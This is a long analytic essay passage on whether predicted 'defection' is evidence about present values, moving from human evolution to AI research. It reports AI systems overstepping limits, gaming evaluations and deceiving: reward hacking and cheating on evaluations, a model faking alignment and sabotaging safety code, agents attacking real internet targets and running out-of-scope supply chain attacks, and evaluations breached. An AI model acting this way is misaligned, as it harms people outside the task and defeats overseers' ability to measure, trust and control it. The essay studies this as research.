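So far there is nothing circular. The evidence about present values supports the forecast, and the forecast supports nothing further.

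It is a mistake to treat the prediction of defection as new evidence for proxy values. Someone who does this thinks, "People will probably defect, and defection is fourteen times as likely if they have proxy values", and multiplies the odds by fourteen. The odds for proxy values rise from 8:1 to 112:1, and the probability from 0.89 to 0.99, even though nobody has learned anything new. Repeating the step would raise the odds to 1,568:1.

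| Situation | Probability of proxy values |
|---|---|
| Before looking at any evidence | 0.50 |
| After looking at present choices and intentions | 0.89 |
| After forecasting a defection | 0.89 |
| After wrongly counting the forecast as an observation | 0.99 |
| After the option arrives and people defect | 0.99 |
| After the option arrives and people don't defect | 0.72 |

The last two rows show why a correct forecast does not change the probability. We expect to end up at 0.99 with a chance of 0.63 and at 0.72 with a chance of 0.37, and the average of these is 0.89, which is our current probability. If we counted only the first possibility, we would be ignoring the chance that the probability will fall.

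Someone can make this mistake without any evidence. At the original even odds, the forecast probability of defection is only 0.375, but someone who counted the forecast as an observed defection would raise the probability of proxy values from 0.5 to 0.93. An optimist could make the same mistake in the other direction, by predicting that people will probably stay loyal to their genes, counting that as an observation, and lowering the probability of proxy values to 0.24.

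Any substantive disagreement should be about the two likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.1. Perhaps people who wanted to spread their genes would often behave as people do today, because of ignorance, cost or shame. Raising the probability of the evidence under target values from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the probability of proxy values to 0.62 and the forecast of defection to 0.45. The pieces of evidence may also not be independent. Low birth rates and unused sperm banks might each favour proxy values by 8 to 1, but we can multiply these ratios to get 64 to 1 only if the two don't share a cause, such as a general social pressure against large families.

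### Versions that make the mistake

Suppose someone argues that humans will all upload, that this means evolution failed, and that selection therefore produces minds that abandon their target. The argument's strength depends on why he expects humans to upload. If his reason is what people want today, he could argue directly from those wants without mentioning uploading. If his reason is that minds produced by selection abandon their targets, he has assumed his conclusion.

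The opponent in the dialogue doesn't make this mistake in his main argument. He says that people are visibly pursuing things other than fitness, and concludes that they will *predictably* score low on fitness once they have the power to get those things. He does invite Cannell's objection when he says that technology has led to more copies of DNA "temporarily", since nobody has seen the growth end. But he doesn't need the word, because he explains population growth as a by-product, and that explanation works however long the growth lasts.

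A commenter on Cannell's essay lists past observations that are mostly sound, but one is questionable. The commenter says that most people racing to build superintelligent AI aren't doing it to spread their genes, which may well be true. The commenter adds that there is no strong reason to expect the future to contain much DNA-based life unless someone successfully aligns such an AI to the goal of producing it. This prediction depends on a view about how hard it is to align AI, so it can't be used to support that view.

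Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the mistake in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*. They predict that the DNA treatment would become ubiquitous, and write that this "reveals us for what we are". But nobody has made that choice, so it can't reveal anything. The prediction rests on the reader's knowledge of parents, who plainly love their children and seldom think about their chromosomes. Still, a mother who imagines the treatment and feels no regret at losing her daughter's DNA has learned something about her present feelings, though not what she would do at the clinic.

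### Dispositions that nothing has triggered

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. "Fragile" describes the glass as it is now: it would break if someone knocked it onto a stone floor. We can tell this because similar glasses have broken, we know something about the structure of glass, and perhaps a light tap chipped the rim last week. None of this evidence comes from a future accident.

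People can also have dispositions that nothing has triggered yet. An official whom nobody has ever tried to bribe may be corruptible. Likewise, it may be true today that most parents would accept the DNA treatment. Under Cannell's rule, people can make this claim as long as they support it with existing observations.

This support is weaker for the DNA treatment than for the glass, because no parents elsewhere have been offered the treatment. Contraception is something like the light tap, in that people give up a few genetic descendants for something they like more. But a couple who stop at two children might still mind very much if their family line ended altogether.

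The best support for the predicted defection is that our ancestors couldn't detect DNA, so we shouldn't expect selection to have given them a drive to preserve the molecule itself. This argument leaves out learned goals. Parents today know about genes and may have come to care about them, as a few prolific sperm donors perhaps have.

Unlike a glass, people can also tell us what they think they would do. They are often wrong, especially about choices unlike any they have made. For example, many people who buy a gym membership in January sincerely expect to still be going in June, but stop before then.

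People can have a disposition that nothing ever triggers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that is proven, cheap and reliable. Parents could be strongly disposed to accept such a treatment even if doctors never manage to provide it. The 0.7 in the worked example therefore combines two probabilities. It could be a 90 per cent chance that people with proxy values would accept on suitable terms, multiplied by a 78 per cent chance that someone will ever offer those terms. If Cannell persuaded us that uploading will probably never be cheap or safe enough, the second figure might fall to 30 per cent and the product to 0.27. Our forecast would be much lower, but our view of what people want would stay the same. The doubts about cost in the comment thread were therefore good objections to the prediction, but not to the claim about present values.

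Philosophers distinguish "it is fragile" from "it would break if dropped". A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive the fall. Social pressure can act like the foam when a man would accept an offer if it weren't for what his neighbours would say. A harder case is a tough plastic cup attached to a machine that would turn it into glass the moment it fell. The cup would break if dropped, but it isn't fragile now.

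People might be like the plastic cup. Suppose uploading arrives together with years of advertising, admiring films and enthusiastic reports from friends who have already uploaded. These could create a wish to upload in people who have no such wish today. They would accept if offered, but it would be misleading to say that their present values explain the choice. A predicted choice supports a claim about present values only if it comes from those values.

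### Three causes of a later defection

Suppose that most people in 2150 give up their DNA. They may want exactly what we want and differ only in having the chance to get it. If so, their choice is good evidence about our values, as modern women's use of contraception was evidence about foragers' values.

People may also have different values by 2150. They may have grown up among adults without DNA and come to think of chromosomes as we think of the appendix. Or the population may have changed, because people with one set of desires left more descendants or brought up more children to share their views. In either case, the defection in 2150 would be poor evidence about the values of anyone alive today.

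Researchers could separate these causes by making the same offer twice. Suppose 30 per cent of a random sample of adults accept the treatment now, and 45 per cent of the same people accept it thirty years later, when 60 per cent of all adults do. Of the final 60 percentage points, 30 come from values people already had, 15 from changes of mind, and 15 from the arrival of new adults. An observer who took the final figure to show what people had wanted all along would think they had been twice as willing to defect as they were.

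People may behave differently because they have new options or because their wishes have changed, and these causes are easy to confuse. Families began to shrink well before the pill, perhaps partly because people's wishes had changed, so anyone who uses falling birth rates to predict what people will do about uploading should allow for a similar change in wishes.

Changes in the population could also make defection less likely, if selection raises fertility again. One critic of Cannell's essay replies that a training process that is still running offers no comfort if it has already produced something that changes much faster than the process does and is about to escape it.

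This seems right about the speeds. A human generation takes about twenty-five years, and engineers might transform or replace the human body within a century. That leaves only three or four generations, too few for selection to do much. But "about to escape" is a forecast about technology, and Cannell can fairly ask what supports it. If uploading is two thousand years away, about eighty generations will pass first.

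### Whether humanity has taken every bargain

Yudkowsky and Soares also base their forecast on what people have done in the past. They write that humanity "has taken the bargain" with tasty food, contraception and every other technology that gave people more of what they like.

This is an ordinary argument from past cases, so it isn't circular in Cannell's sense. Its strength depends on how many cases there are and how they were chosen. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate. If something has happened on all of n occasions, and we knew nothing else beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.75 for two cases and about 0.92 for ten. But the rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones and that nobody picked the earlier ones because of how they turned out. Contraception and sugar are among the most successful products in history,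 so a search for examples of temptation would probably have found them.

Their wording also makes a counterexample hard to find. The claim covers technologies that give people more of what they like. If people turned one down, a defender could say that they evidently didn't like it enough. To avoid this, we would have to decide what people like before seeing whether they accept the technology.

People clearly like intense pleasure. Heroin has offered it for more than a century, but most people who could get heroin never try it. Even among the Efe, Symons's example of people facing a new temptation, many did not smoke. The uptake of a temptation can also reverse. About four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and only about one in ten does today.

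Laws and professional rules have held back other technologies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Many countries also forbid reproductive cloning. It's unclear whether humanity has refused these technologies, because some parents might have accepted gene editing eagerly if the law had let them, and governments may change their minds when the technique is safer.

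Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such refusals, since they expect some people would hold out against the DNA treatment at first. But if we can call any refusal a delay, no refusal can count against the pattern. A fair test needs a time limit. For example, we might count a technology as refused if it has been safe, cheap and legal for fifty years and most people still don't use it.

The prediction should also include how many people have to accept, because among eight billion people, somebody will take almost any bargain. Half of humanity accepting would be enough to show that people often choose proxies over passing on their genes, but human genes would be in danger of disappearing only if nearly everyone took the DNA treatment.

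The reasons for a refusal matter more than the number of refusals. People who avoid heroin want to keep their health, their jobs and their families. They are giving up one proxy for the sake of others, and hardly any of them are thinking about their genes. Their refusal is a counterexample to the pattern, but it doesn't show that they value the target. People would show that they value it if they liked a technology in every other way but refused it because it would leave them with fewer genetic descendants. Couples who turn down donor eggs may come closest, though a desire for likeness or family ties could also explain their choice.

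The past is therefore good evidence that people usually decide by weighing their proxies against each other. It is much weaker evidence that they will accept any particular offer, because one proxy can always conflict with another. People who are disgusted by the thought of uploading, or think it would kill them, have a good proxy-based reason to refuse.

### The charge that the theory can't be wrong

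A related complaint is that no observation could count against a prediction of late defection. If humans or AI systems behave well, its supporters can always answer that the defection hasn't happened yet.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay opens by mentioning critics who say that their work will destroy the world. Because Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping the development of superintelligent AI, the three founders have a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to reject it.

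Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They write that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and often give them new tools and powers, yet rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many different goals could lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that many goals could also lead a co-worker to bring home-made cookies to the office. He may be generous, or he may be planning to poison everybody, but they consider the second explanation implausible without specific evidence.

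The cookie example shows how much depends on prior knowledge. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies are hardly evidence for either. We trust the colleague because we know that an enormous number of people have brought food to work and almost none of them were murderers. We have no such record of good or bad behaviour for AI systems much more capable than people. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the founders of Mechanize, agrees with them that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make the arguments wrong, and that much depends on a person's priors and the weight they give to theory.

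In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to the founders, S.K. points out that no known AI model could live independently of humans or take over the world, and that a model that doesn't believe it could succeed is unlikely to try. Takeover wasn't an option for the systems people were using, so its absence is weak evidence of whether they would choose it if they could.

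This answer is correct but incomplete. If good behaviour from weak systems isn't evidence that they are safe, the answer's supporters can't count that behaviour as a success for their theory either. They need to say what the theory predicts weak systems will do with the smaller options they already have, such as a chance to cheat on a coding task.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of this kind, in six groups of incidents from 2025 and earlier. The incidents include a model that blackmailed people in tests, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and one that flattered its users after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the systems pursue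 proxies. If a system flatters people because flattery earned approval in training, it is pursuing a proxy whether or not humans also flatter each other.

A better challenge is to ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares would have become less confident if none of the incidents had happened. An observation can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against it. So if they would have been just as confident without the incidents, the incidents can't properly raise their confidence, for the same reason that a forecast couldn't in the worked example.

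The theory also has to predict something that its rivals don't. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputes that MIRI or Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting how modern systems misbehave. Researchers already knew that a learning program can exploit a badly designed reward. The commenter quotes a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, which describes a program that rode a simulated bicycle and earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. So when a newer system exploits its reward, it confirms what nearly everybody in the field already accepted, and doesn't show who is right about far more capable future systems.

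Another commenter there thinks the demand for data is misplaced, because some of the arguments are logical. If a person can work out a strategy for deceiving the trainers that current models are too weak to carry out, that alone is reason to worry about stronger ones. The commenter complains that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, critics call the setting artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is possible. This argument supports the claim that a late defection can happen, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's high confidence, because it doesn't show how likely one is.

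Yudkowsky took up the underlying issue more than a year before the essay appeared, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. It tells a story about a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Everyone who invested and withdrew after two years has received 144 per cent of the original sum. The spokesman says he is simply predicting more of the same, and that the sceptics rely on elaborate theories about the owner's hidden motives.

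The sceptic in the story replies that both predictions need a theory. An honest owner and a scheming one would both have paid the early investors, so the payments don't show which he is. Generalizing only to similar circumstances doesn't help, because people can disagree about which circumstances are similar. Cannell faces this problem when he extends the last ten thousand years of human success into the future. He regards uploading as one more invention in a long series, while his critics regard it as the point where humans defect, like the owner leaving with the money.

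A claim can also be easy to refute without being probable. A single toss of an ordinary coin has an even chance of refuting the claim that it always lands heads and can't refute the claim that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe that the coin always lands heads.

Yudkowsky is right about the logic, but his example makes the sceptic's position look stronger than it is for AI. We distrust the scheme in his example because many such frauds have collapsed before. The sceptic in the story says we must judge by which sorts of creature are common in our world. We know quite a lot about swindlers, but we know of only one species that selection made generally intelligent, and people disagree about whether it will defect. A claim that is hard to check may be true, but it usually deserves less confidence than one that has passed many tests.

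### Observations that would count against the claim now

The claim that people *already* have proxy values is much easier to test than a claim about the distant future. In the comments on Cannell's essay, one participant describes two possible worlds. In one, human drives serve fitness only while conditions resemble those of our ancestors and people don't have too much power. In the other, the drives keep serving fitness even when people have vast power. The participant asks what we could observe today that would tell us which world we are in. Cannell again points to human population growth. That growth is evidence that the drives keep serving fitness through a good deal of change, but it doesn't test them against an option that gives people what they want and passes on none of their genes.

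Some tests would, and none of them needs new technology.

| Test | Result that would count against proxy values |
|---|---|
| Tell a random group of healthy men how donation affects their number of descendants, and make it easy and private | A large share of them donate, and would pay to do it |
| Describe the same life-extending treatment to two groups, and tell only one group that it removes DNA | Far fewer people accept when the DNA goes, even though likeness and family ties stay the same |
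| Sell people who plan to have no children a cheap way to store eggs or sperm for anonymous use after their death | Most of them buy it |
| Follow people who suddenly become rich | They spend much of the money on having more genetic children |
| Ask couples who use contraception about their plans, and check their family size later | Most of them are spacing births and end up with as many children as they can raise |

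The second test is the cleanest because it changes only one thing. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept the treatment when it preserves DNA and only 20 per cent when it doesn't, and that a gap this large has a probability of 0.05 if people have proxy values and 0.6 if they have target values. The odds for proxy values would then fall from 8:1 to 2:3, and the probability from 0.89 to 0.40. A single survey could therefore count heavily against the claim that people have proxy values, so the claim is falsifiable.

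The researchers would have to word the offer carefully. People might refuse because they assume that a child without DNA wouldn't look like them, or that such a drastic procedure must be dangerous. People also lose nothing by refusing an imaginary offer. A real payment, even a small one, would be better, which is why the third test asks people to buy something.

If all five tests came out as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, that would strengthen the case that people have proxy values today. We still wouldn't know whether anyone will ever offer the DNA treatment on good enough terms, or whether the people offered it will want what we want.

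## Experiments and evaluations in which AI systems meet new options

Researchers can give an AI system a new option without changing the system, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training stops. People, by contrast, keep learning while they consider an offer.

Much of the evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret because it compares a stronger system that misbehaves with a weaker one that misbehaves less. The weaker system may have had the same disposition but lacked the skill to act on it, or its training may have given it a different disposition. If it lacked the skill, we can't infer its disposition from its better behaviour.

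### Small agents in video games

The early experiments used small neural networks that learned to play games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places without training the agent further. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

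On every training level, the agent got the coin by reaching the end. Moving the coin let the agent do one without the other, just as contraception let people have sex without pregnancy. Since the weights hadn't changed, whatever made the agent run past the coin was already there when training ended. This is the clearest AI result in which a new option exposed a disposition the agent already had.

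It is less clear whether the agent was disposed to move right or to reach the wall, since the two had always coincided. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was moving right. But the system also contained a "critic", a component that estimates future reward and so guides the training of the component that acts. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single answer to what the agent valued.

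In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the researchers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training didn't distinguish between the two. Steven Byrnes raises the same kind of question about whether evolution rewarded DNA or anything that does the same job.

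The failure that looked most human came from a maze with keys and chests. Each chest the agent opened earned it a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

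Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it could collect keys more often than it could open chests, and the two went together in training. Valuing keys also does little harm while keys are scarce. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests. On most levels with three keys, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still goes on to open the chests. On most levels with ten keys, it makes long detours for keys it will never use, so a loss that was too small to notice when keys were scarce becomes large.

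Despite a common objection that networks this small could not represent the intended goal, the networks in the coin experiment were able to learn it, but nothing in their original training favoured it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents of the same kind became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese always lay somewhere in the top right region, the agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers made that region quite large.

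The objection is right about a different goal. The agents didn't know that anybody had trained them or wanted anything from them, so they couldn't have understood what their trainers wanted and decided to ignore it. In Soares's comparison, they are like the apes, who could not reason about fitness, rather than the humans who can and still use condoms. The experiments show that an agent rewarded for the right thing can still learn the wrong goal when that goal fits the training just as well. They don't show what a system would do if it understood the difference between the two goals.

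Meeting new options can also correct an agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, with no information about reward there, and came to pursue the coin. Proxies can also be useful. Langosco and colleagues cite 2010 work by Singh and others in which agents with little experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when their training rewarded a proxy instead. This supports Jacob Cannell's view that a limited brain may serve fitness best by pursuing other things, but it doesn't show what happens when the limits are lifted.

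### Agents trained on a flawed reward

In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent learned something else. Developers can also reward the wrong thing and get an agent that pursues it very well without doing what they intended. Many of the AI examples in this debate are of this second kind, whereas the story about evolution and contraception is of the first.

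Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how such failures depend on an agent's ability. They built nine flawed rewards, which they call proxy rewards, in four simulated environments and trained agents on them. They then scored the agents on the true reward, which measures what a designer would have wanted.

In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp. The highway traffic then never has to slow down, so the average speed goes up, but the average journey takes much longer because the people in the stopped car are stuck. The switch from merging to stopping happens suddenly at a certain network size.

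| Environment | Flawed rewards tried | Designer's goal fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood sugar control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

So the score on the designer's goal fell in five cases and did not fall in four. In one of the harmless cases, the agent flew a plane in Riverraid and was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the designer wanted points. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better, survived longer and picked up points for passing checkpoints. Both the agent's reward and the designer's score therefore rose, as with option F in the made-up example. A few agents were exceptions because they exploited a bug that let them survive without flying anywhere.

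Of the cases in which Pan and colleagues measured how the two scores were related, the traffic example was the only one where a higher flawed reward usually went with a worse result for the designer. In the others, the two scores were positively correlated, but the score on the designer's goal still sometimes fell as the agents became more capable.

In the blood sugar case, larger networks did worse only by some patients' standards. They kept the patient safer but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues scored them on cost, as a patient who struggles to pay would. At the prices they used, one emergency visit cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the safer treatment still cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might well prefer it.

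Pan and colleagues also varied ability in other ways. They rounded the traffic agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps give the agent more actions to choose from, so this is the most direct test of a larger option set. Agents with finer control earned about the same flawed reward but did worse on the designer's goal. With longer training in a version of Riverraid that penalized jerky movement too little, both scores rose at first, and then the score on the designer's goal fell while the flawed reward kept rising. That version appears to be one of the four in which larger networks did no harm, so the count of five in nine might be different for other kinds of ability.

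Each network in these experiments learned its behaviour separately, so the results don't show an agent revealing values it already had. Blocking the ramp always earned more reward, and the smaller networks were physically able to do it, since stopping a car takes no skill. But only a large enough network discovered in training that blocking the ramp earned more.

### Language models that learned to cheat

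Unlike the game-playing agents, language models can read instructions and describe what their users want. They also have far more options once a developer lets them write and run code.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studies what happens when one of the company's Claude models learns to cheat in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests when it doesn't work. The researchers taught a model about several ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model had not been through this kind of training before.

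The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When it worked as a coding agent on an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

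Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer, using examples that looked like conversations with a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who had tested it only by talking to it would have thought the problem was solved. The weights were the same in both settings, so working as an agent exposed a disposition the model already had. Training had created that disposition not long before, when the model learned to cheat.

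MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked. Developers can stop the cheating, for instance by fixing the tasks. They can vary the safety training so that it covers agents as well as chatbots. They can also tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model then cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers think that a model which breaks the rules to get its reward also learns to be the sort of model that breaks rules, whereas a model with permission to cheat does not.

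This matters for the argument about new options because two models with nearly the same record of rewarded behaviour behaved very differently in new situations, so the record alone did not determine what they would do. Their behaviour also depended on how they interpreted what they had been rewarded for. Developers could influence that interpretation with a sentence of instructions, whereas natural selection had no such way to influence our ancestors.

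The results show that misbehavior can happen in a developer's real training tasks as well as in toy games. The rates don't measure how often released models misbehave, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and deliberately taught the model to cheat.

### Cheating on tests of ability

By 2026 cheating had become common enough to make it hard to measure what models can do. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. It counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than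 by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 40 per cent if we ignore those tasks. We can't tell from these results how many of the five, if any, the model would have solved honestly. METR doesn't regard any of its own three figures as a robust measurement.

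METR thinks Sol's abilities at software and research tasks were not far beyond those of the best existing models, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI shared. If that is right, some models of similar ability cheated less than Sol, and differences in skill probably don't explain the whole gap. Differences in training might. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so a single cheating rate doesn't measure a fixed trait.

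METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to hide it. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't distinguish a model whose misbehavior has been fixed from one that has learned to conceal it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

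In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that every model it examined cheated and that cheating occurred in all of its capability evaluations. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the number of models at five, with 475 runs for each.

Some of the models evidently knew the rules. According to The Decoder, Sol raised concerns about actions the task prohibited and then took them anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Ignorance, one of the rival explanations for neglecting a target, can't account for these cases. But the models may not have been neglecting their target. If their training rewarded finished tasks and seldom caught cheating, then cheating served the target, and the models neglected their developers'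 intentions instead.

The Decoder also reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed constant. Suppose two models each cheat in one run out of twenty. The weaker one only spoils its own test score, while the stronger one finds a way of cheating that affects computers outside the test. The two models might have identical dispositions, and the consequences might differ only because the stronger one is more capable.

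### Incidents on the live internet

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol.

AISI had told the agents to break into three simulated environments. OpenAI says the instructions identified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. But AISI had also given the agents real internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions started attacking real targets.

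If he is right, the incident is better evidence about the test than about the models' values. A person hired to break into things, and given the tools and an open door, may go too far without being especially malicious. But most of the 122 runs involved no such action, so the conditions did not make it inevitable. The two models' counts are also hard to compare, because a model that is better at attacking can do more in each run.

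In four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed what it was told, it didn't know that its options included harming real people. Its choices would then show how it acts when it thinks the victims are imaginary, not that it was willing to harm real ones. Anthropic looked for similar cases with an automated search that included a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Such incidents seem to be very rare across all of Anthropic's testing, although we can't tell from this figure how often Claude had a comparable opportunity.

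In July 2026, autonomous agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

After these incidents, AISI tested whether newer models would do similar things. It ran three OpenAI models in a simulation with no connection to live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off, and asked them to carry out a security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three, completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for one, and the software was out of scope.

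The more capable model more often did something that its developers didn't want, which seems to fit what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But each figure combines how often a model tried with how often it succeeded when it tried. If Sol tried just as often and usually failed, the two models might have the same disposition.

Other tests give some idea of the difference in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the two models on long cyberattack scenarios and on shorter tasks, including simulated network attacks. Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at the long scenarios and Sol in 27 per cent. On the simulated network attacks, Astra succeeded in 100 per cent and Sol in 94 per cent. We can roughly estimate how often each model tried by dividing AISI's rates by these success rates.

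| If success at the attack was like success at | Astra would have tried in | Sol would have tried in |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's long scenarios | 49% of runs | 23% of runs |
| Irregular's simulated network attacks | 29% of runs | 7% of runs |

On either assumption, Astra tried at least twice as often as Sol, so a difference in ability would explain only part of the gap. But neither of Irregular's tests is the same as AISI's. If Astra tried in 49 per cent of runs, Sol could have tried just as often if only about 13 per cent of its attempts succeeded, which is possible. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Sol never succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, while Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish. That test must have been harder for Sol than the supply chain attack, which it sometimes completed. A setup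 error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

GPT-5.5's score of zero leaves the same question open. AISI had earlier described it as one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. But it may still have been too weak for this attack, or it may never have tried.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Asking takes no hacking skill, so this looks like a real difference in disposition, probably from training. It makes Astra seem more careful in one respect, but Astra was less careful with the reply. An automated message told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the message was probably automated.

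AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This test is more informative about Astra than the comparison with Sol is, because the model stays the same and only the instructions change. If the attacks became rarer, as "occasionally" suggests, some of the earlier ones may have come from Astra interpreting unclear limits loosely. The remaining attacks are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

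OpenAI, however, says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in a much larger simulation, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra did worse than Sol on one kind of misbehaviour, searching for login credentials.

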